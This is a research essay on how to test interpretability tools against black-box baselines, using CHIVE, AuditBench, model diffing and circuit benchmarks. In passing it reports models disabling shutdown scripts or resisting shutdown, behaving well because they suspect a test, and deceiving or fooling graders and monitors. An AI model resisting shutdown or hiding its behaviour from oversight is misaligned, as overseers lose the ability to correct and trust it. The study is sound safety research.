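Once someone has noticed a specific behaviour, choosing between hypotheses is probably harder than coming up with them. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always name an approximately correct cause within 10 to 100 guesses. An investigator can test all of these if each test means sampling 30 replies, but if each means retraining a large model, a tool that moved the right guess from twentieth place to second would be very valuable. Such a tool has to produce output that is more likely under the right hypothesis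 than under the others. A description that mentions famous streamers doesn't meet this requirement, because it is about as likely whether the model copied a name or recalled it.

*Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a similar division of labour in investigations of models that cheated or deceived. Reading the models' written reasoning was a key first step in forming hypotheses, and careful edits to the prompt or environment were by far the most effective way to verify them. It also warns that it can be hard to tell what an edit has changed. Renaming two parameters is a clean edit, but making a scenario "more realistic" may change many things at once.

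### What the test leaves out

The predictors could read activations but not change them, which ruled out steering and experiments like replacing Texas with California. Karvonen and colleagues had a good reason for the restriction, because a predictor that could edit the prompt or the activations could more or less run the experiment it was supposed to predict. But we can learn little from the result about methods that rely on intervention. All three tools also read activations, so the result may not apply to methods that trace connections between a model's parts.

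The highest score a tool could achieve is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. Two other studies give some idea of whether activations contain useful information missing from the transcript.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a model's answer would have changed without a hint or a malicious instruction. Some monitors read the model's activations from the original conversation, while others read its activations on an altered version, such as a paraphrase or reformatted text. Using the original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, though the advantage was often larger when paraphrasing the prompt changed the correct label. The original activations therefore seem to contain some extra information,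 but not much on average.

The other evidence comes from training models to predict their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 CHIVE claims about itself, and it then predicted its own behaviour roughly as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on an equal amount of data about Qwen, it predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. This suggests that Qwen learned general facts about its behaviour and did not draw on private access to its own computation.

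*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reached a different conclusion. It trained a larger Qwen model to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had given in to a user or lied. Its mean AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two other models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. That gap is weaker evidence of private access than it appears, because these two models may simply have been poor monitors. Both scored well below the outside model, which had no such training.

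The most important limit is that anyone with access to the model can answer CHIVE's questions by running the edit, but developers need interpretability most when they can't do that. A commenter, apparently the co-author Sam Marks, makes this point under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a blog post about the study. The commenter's example is a model that refrains from seriously harming someone because it suspects a test. The obvious experiment is to make the scenario more realistic, but it is hard to write a convincing one in which a model could kill a person.

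Marks nevertheless thought that the tools could have helped on CHIVE, and counted the result against them. In one case, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story, and chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies. Its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. A tool could have revealed that the show's position was unusually prominent in the activations. Another commenter suggested that such habits may come from simple correlations in the training data, such as lists of shows tending to start with the best one. That would leave little processing for a tool to detect.

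CHIVE also leaves out rare failures. A behaviour that occurs in one reply in a thousand would never pass the 30% threshold, though it might matter far more to a developer than Gemma's arithmetic. The behaviours it finds are mostly simple, and more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations. Karvonen and colleagues still do not see failure on simple, checkable causes as an encouraging sign for harder ones. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, including many claims about what a model believed. Saying that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction without that belief, which is a prediction about a different prompt.

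### Why planted quirks might be easier

The same kinds of tools have done better in some auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because narrow training makes a planted quirk show up in the activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. If a model is keeping a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that are active just before its reply but don't appear in the prompt. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", so nothing looks out of place.

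An experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, reported in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), provides some evidence for this. They built activation oracles from models with planted fixations on either Italian food or submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but detected the other one. The same pattern appeared in 20 models with secret words. Apparently, an oracle detects a fixation only when it does not share it.

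Part of the problem may also be in the tools. Researchers usually build activation oracles and NLAs from the model they want to study, so these tools start with the model's natural habits and may treat them as normal. If so, an oracle built from a different model might do better. This can't fully explain the failures, because an SAE is not a copy of the model and it didn't help on CHIVE either.

For SAEs, however, there may be little difference between planted and natural behaviours. They gave little benefit on AuditBench and didn't reliably help in the automated audit of the model with a hidden objective. The difference is clearer for NLAs and activation oracles.

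Even for those tools, auditing games and CHIVE differ in the task as well as in the origin of the behaviour. CHIVE provides a description of the behaviour and tests only predictions of whether a particular edit would change it. A tool good at suggesting topics could therefore succeed in an auditing game and fail on CHIVE, even if both used the same model.

Running CHIVE on a model with a planted quirk would help separate these explanations. The same predictor could use the same tools to judge claims about the planted behaviour and the model's natural ones. If the tools helped only with the planted behaviour, the unusual traces it leaves would be the likely reason. If they helped with neither, the difference between the tasks would be a better explanation.

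## Designing a test that a tool can fail

Most of the pieces of a good test already exist, but in different studies. AuditBench has a chat-only baseline but no clean models. CHIVE has natural behaviours, but its predictors don't have to discover them. Researchers could combine these strengths in a single protocol.

### The protocol

1. Choose the failures and write the scoring rules before anyone runs the tool. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever the tool found is what the researchers were looking for. The rules should cover how precise a diagnosis has to be, how many guesses an investigator gets and what a wrong guess costs. This is also the time to check that each flawed model shows its flaw much more often than the original model does.

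2. Include models without the flaw, because a tool that flags everything will catch every flawed model. The clean models need the same amount of extra training, on harmless material. If only the flawed models had extra training, a tool could pass by detecting the training rather than the flaw.

3. Blind the investigators. They should not know which models have flaws, or how many do, since someone who knows that half are flawed will tend to flag about half. Whoever scores the reports should not know which tool the investigator had.

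4. Compare the tool with no tool, a cheap black-box method and a scrambled version of the tool, and give every group the same time and budget. The group without a tool provides the baseline for uplift. The black-box group shows whether looking inside the model is worth the trouble, and the scrambled version shows whether the content of the tool's output matters.

5. Plant the flaws in several ways and in more than one base model, because a tool that does well with one training method may do badly with another.

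6. Add failures that nobody planted, since planted ones may be easier to find. Careful edits to the prompt can supply a partial answer key, and so can faulty examples in the training data.

7. Require a prediction or a repair that follows from the diagnosis. A vague diagnosis can sound right to a judge who knows the answer, but it won't tell anyone which change to the prompt will stop the failure.

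8. Publish every case, including the false leads and the searches that found nothing. Readers can't work out a success rate from successes alone.

The least familiar of these comparisons uses a scrambled version of the tool. For an SAE, researchers could shuffle the labels among the features, so that the investigator still gets a list of plausible phrases, but one unrelated to the model. For an NLA or an activation oracle, they could supply activations from an unrelated conversation. If investigators do as well with the scrambled tool as with the real one, the benefit probably comes from something else, such as being prompted to try more topics.

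A simple baseline is also more informative alongside a stronger one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons could detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. With only one of these comparisons, the neurons would have looked like either the best option or a failure. With both, a developer can see that neurons may be worth using when there are no labelled examples.

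Scrambling won't rule out every mistake. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it unexpectedly found a rate of 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that researchers then subtracted a steering direction for being tested, computed from a single pair of prompts, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. This suggests that the model had behaved well because it suspected a test. But the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case the steering itself could have produced the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts this but considers it an important possibility to check. Comparing the direction with random ones wouldn't settle what it contains. It would help more to make the tests more realistic without any steering, which should also raise the rate if the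 diagnosis is right.

The same post describes a diagnosis that led to a successful prediction. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that the machine would shut down before it finished them. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that the cause was confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, rather than self-preservation. If so, a clear statement of priority should fix the behaviour. The team added one to the prompt, and Gemini always complied. The team needed no white-box tool for this diagnosis, so an interpretability tool tested on this case would have had a hard baseline to beat. The diagnosis may not carry over to other models, since Palisade Research found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown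 even with the clearer instruction.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory prepares 40 versions of a chatbot. Ten invent citations, ten defer to users who are wrong, and the other 20 are clean. Investigators using a new tool flag 14 of the 20 flawed models and 6 of the 20 clean ones.

In this test, 14 of the 20 flagged models really have a flaw, or 70%. That figure depends on the laboratory's decision to make half the models flawed. Suppose that only 5% of real models have one of these flaws. Then, by Bayes' rule,

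P(flaw | flag) = (0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.11

Among 1,000 real models, 50 might have a flaw. If the investigators flag 35 of the flawed models and 285 of the 950 clean ones, only 35 of the 320 flagged models, or about 11%, have a flaw.

Whether 11% is good enough depends on what the laboratory does when the tool flags a model. If it only has to look up a few dozen citations, a flag that roughly doubles the probability of a flaw might be well worth having. If it has to delay a release for a month, users will soon abandon a tool whose flags are wrong about nine times in ten. For half the flags to be right at the same 70% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 3.7%. To show with 95% confidence that a tool meets that standard, the laboratory would have to test it on about 80 clean models without a single false alarm.

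The next question is how much the tool contributed. Investigators without it find 12 of the 20 flawed models, so the uplift is 70% − 60%, or 10 percentage points. If the two groups' results are independent, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.6 × 0.4/20) = 0.15

An uplift of 10 points with a standard error of 15 has a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +39 points, so the tool might help investigators a lot or make them worse.

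With 180 flawed models for each group, the standard error would fall to 5 points, and an observed uplift of 10 would be two standard errors from zero. But if the true uplift is 10 points, the observed one will fall below that about half the time, so a study of this size would miss a real benefit as often as it found one. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, which requires

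n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.10² ≈ 350

flawed models per group. Large effects need far fewer. If the tool raised the success rate from 60% to 90%, about 30 models per group would be enough.

The laboratory can save a lot of work by giving both groups the same models, with different investigators. Suppose both groups find 11 of the 20 flawed models, only the group with the tool finds 3, only the group without it finds 1, and neither finds the other 5. The totals are still 14 and 12, but the standard error drops to about 10 points because models that are easy or hard for everyone no longer add noise to the comparison. About 150 flawed models would then settle the question, which is still nearly three times as many as AuditBench has. Repeating each audit many times, as AuditBench does, averages out chance differences between runs, but it can't show how the tool would do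 on flaws that are not in the set.

A tool can also help investigators find more flaws while making their flags less reliable. Suppose the investigators without the tool flagged only 2 of the clean models. Their flags would have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1 = 6, compared with 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, for the group with the tool. Among real models, a flag from someone without the tool would be right about 24% of the time. The tool would have helped investigators find two more flawed models, but their flags would be less than half as likely to be right.

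Diagnosing a model also takes more than flagging it. If the investigators know that a flawed model has one of these two flaws, and they name the right one in 8 of the 14 models they flag, they have done little better than chance. Naming the right flaw still doesn't identify its cause. Suppose an investigator concludes that one model invents citations because it treats a request for sources as an order to supply some. If that is right, the model should invent far fewer citations when the user adds that it is fine to have no sources. The laboratory should write down how large a drop would support the diagnosis before sampling the replies.

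### What a cheap baseline can reveal

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE method with a much simpler one. Model diffing means looking for differences in behaviour between two models, such as two releases of the same chatbot, without deciding beforehand what to look for. The study gave both models in each pair the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected their answers.

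The SAE method passes each prompt and answer through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for SAE features that are active more often on one model's answers. A language model then turns these features into hypotheses, such as "Model A uses more tables". In the simpler method, which uses no SAE, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis.

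To test the hypotheses, a judge read answers to 500 new prompts and decided which model's answer showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did. The judge did not know which model the hypothesis pointed to. Kempf and colleagues calculated two scores:

frequency = pairs that show the behaviour / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the predicted model shows it more / pairs that show the behaviour

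Earlier work used a measure that in effect combines frequency and accuracy as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of the pairs and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. The combined score can also rank the most important finding so low that a developer who reads only the top hypotheses would miss it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of the pairs, so it scored 0.03. The hypothesis that the model gives shorter answers was 94.2% accurate and applied to 82.6% of the pairs, so it scored 0.73.

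Both methods found the harmful advice, so a language model could find it just by reading the answers. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like a clear success for SAEs, because nobody had told the method what to look for. Only the simpler method detected that the altered model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency across all three pairs of models, but the SAE's hypotheses tended to be about small details. For example, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The simpler method reported that the preview used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the difference by counting tables, which appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.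 Nobody had planted this difference, so the Gemini comparison also shows how to get a partial answer key for natural behaviour.

The baseline was just as useful when both methods failed to find that another model had learned to assume its user was female. If Kempf and colleagues had tested only the SAE method, its failure would have counted against SAEs. Because both failed, they looked for a common cause and found that the assumption never showed in the wording of the answers, and that few of the prompts gave it a chance to. No method that reads only those answers could have detected it. A tool that reads the altered model's own activations might have, and an interpretability tool has the best chance of showing uplift in this kind of case.

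For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about SAEs applied to a suspect model's internals. Here the SAE was applied to a third model as it processed other models' answers, so the comparison was with a language model at understanding text, which language models do very well. The comparison also scored only the hypotheses that the methods produced, so outside the planted cases it could not count differences that both methods missed. Giving each method two sets of answers from the same model would be an additional control. Any difference a method reported would be a false alarm, although the test on new prompts should catch many of these.

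### Circuits with known answers

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know the behaviour it causes but not the mechanism behind it. For example, if they train a model to flatter users, they don't know which attention heads are responsible. To check an explanation of the mechanism, they need models whose internal workings they already know.

One way to get such models is with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Each step of the program corresponds to a particular part of the network. The resulting weights look unnatural, so InterpBench, an earlier benchmark, trained more realistic networks to carry out the same steps in the same parts. The group of parts that produces a behaviour is called a circuit.

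*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, which is built from 84 of these networks. The researchers used the original programs to label what each of the 163 parts in the circuits does. For example, one network calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. A part in its first layer marks each x, and an attention head in its second layer averages the marks.

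An agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It observes each part, proposes what the part does and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the proposal, it tries again. It then assigns the part one of five roles, describes the part in words and says what the whole network does. Khan and colleagues tried four language models as the agent:

| Model | Correct role | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
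|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Identifying a part's role is the easiest task. Because 72 of the 163 parts have the same role, an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. Qwen's role score of 67% looks close to the other models' scores, but its descriptions were much worse, so it could often pick the right category but not explain what the part did. Even the best description score was only 0.59. The stronger models' first hypotheses usually fitted their observations, and more of their failures came later, from incomplete tests, code that crashed, or hypotheses they never resolved.

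Two language models graded every description. Khan and colleagues used the lower grade because they considered it worse to credit a false claim about a mechanism than to undervalue an incomplete one. This also limits the advantage a model gets from grading its own work. On a sample of 68 descriptions, the grades agreed well with those of two people who did not know which model had written each description.

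Khan and colleagues also left out two circuits for a heavily studied task because an agent might remember the published answer instead of working it out, a problem for any test that uses famous cases. They did test the agent on one published circuit, which adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the circuit's 10 parts correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. This is encouraging, but the answers used for grading came from an earlier human analysis and not from a program, so they are less certain.

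AgenticInterpBench doesn't yet test diagnosis, because its networks work as intended and the agent is told where the circuit is. Researchers could adapt it by putting a bug in the program before building the network. Suppose the letter-counting program also counted the letter y by mistake. The right diagnosis would be that the first part marks the wrong letters, and the repair would be to change which letters it marks. Researchers could then score the location, the explanation and the repair separately. Because the bug would be there from the start of training, this approach might also avoid the conspicuous traces that narrow training leaves in a finished model. Researchers would need to compare the results with those of agents that see only the inputs and outputs, since such an agent could find this bug from a few good examples. The networks are also small, and a tool that can explain one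 with two or three relevant parts may not help with a chatbot.

### Who wants practical tests, and why

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to favour practical tests partly because of its work on SAEs. In the first half of 2024, the team tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately while keeping few features active. It succeeded, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled learning little in those months about whether SAEs helped. The team learned much more from trying them on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, mostly because the results were poor.

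The team calls such tasks proxy tasks because they stand in for a goal that nobody can test yet, such as finding the hidden aims of a future AI system. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers judge a proxy by asking whether success at it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. It also recommends trying prompts, probes and steering before anything more complicated. A proxy task can still test understanding, for example by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

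Lindsey gives somewhat different reasons for Anthropic's shift towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this trend continues, the black-box methods that now beat interpretability tools could get worse, and a tool that provides no uplift this year might provide some next year. This possibility is a good reason to keep repeating the comparisons without assuming how they will turn out.

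### Does basic science pay off too late for such tests?

Many researchers think that judging tools by their practical results will deprive the most important work of support. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by working out their benefits in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and they would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would produce benefits within ten years.

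In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives a personal view, Leo Gao of OpenAI compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives the programmer a little information, which can easily be misleading. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks that fully understanding networks would similarly help to separate hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, for instance about whether a model is scheming. This understanding should also carry over better to future models, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see when it will stop working.

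The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, though its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They want some of the field to continue with it, but they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it most. As a compromise, they suggest exploring freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a prediction or task that confirms the insight. They report that Lindsey's team at Anthropic leans further towards exploration and finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 began with that kind of open-ended curiosity.

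Newton and Darwin are also exemplars, in the sense used for interpretability tools. They show that curiosity can lead to great discoveries, but not how often it does, because nobody lists the open-ended programmes that failed. One commenter replied to Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Neither side gives a count, so we can't tell from history how the field should divide its effort.

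Whether a developer can trust a particular tool's output today is a separate question from whether the research behind it deserves funding. Someone could reasonably expect full reverse-engineering to succeed in fifteen years and still refuse to accept a current circuit diagram as grounds for releasing a model.

Gao also accepts measurement. In one test Gao favours, researchers use a written explanation of a feature to simulate when the feature should be active, then put the simulated values into the model. If the explanation is right, the model should work as well as before. Another test checks whether a proposed circuit is enough to produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. A useless tool would certainly fail these tests, but the strictest versions give every existing technique a score of zero. Researchers therefore have to use weaker versions to tell good techniques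 from bad ones.

Researchers have made some progress on the weaker versions. In 2022, they needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models it had trained specially to be easy to interpret. A commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind and because some of its parts compensate when others are removed. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

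### Won't people game the benchmarks?

When a test is fixed, people are tempted to improve the score without improving the tool. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly thinks "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that competition with black-box baselines favours any method that beats the baseline, whether or not it produces understanding.

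This is a real problem, but it affects other measures too. Someone can game an SAE's reconstruction error or average interpretability score just as easily, and Gao expects researchers to find flaws in the measures of full understanding and replace them. The DeepMind team responds by continually asking how a proxy might diverge from the real goal, and by testing tools on different data. Keeping the flaws secret also helps, as in the competition with hidden trojans, provided that the organisers replace them after each round. Requiring a prediction gives some protection against the problem raised in the critique, because a tool that passes by relying on a superficial cue will tend to fail when someone changes the cue but not the underlying cause.

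A commenter on Gao's post pointed out that if developers use a tool's signal to correct a model, the training also rewards changes that hide whatever the tool detects. A tool could therefore pass every test in the protocol and then stop working once developers began to train against it. The commenter thought that a deeper understanding of the model might hold up better, which is plausible but untested. Developers who train against a tool's output should test the tool again afterwards, using flaws that played no part in the training.

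### What if the tool is meant for something else?

A tool may also fail a test that doesn't measure what the tool does well. Nanda makes this argument for SAEs, which had poor results at detection but which the DeepMind team found "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations.

The argument is sound, and the remedy is to test whether a tool meant to suggest unexpected explanations does so. Researchers can give investigators a model without describing its flaw, count how many of their hypotheses hold up on new data, and compare that with the result from a language model that reads the flawed model's answers. Kempf and colleagues did almost exactly this, and their SAE method had no clear advantage, although it did not use the suspect model's own activations. AuditBench's agents also got little benefit from SAEs when they had to discover an unknown behaviour. Nanda's impression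 may still be right for expert researchers who can follow up a strange feature, a group that neither study tested.

Evaluators can fairly ask a tool's makers to state its purpose before the test. A tool meant for generating hypotheses should not be marked down for being poor at detecting failures. But if its makers choose that purpose only after seeing where it failed, no result could count against it.
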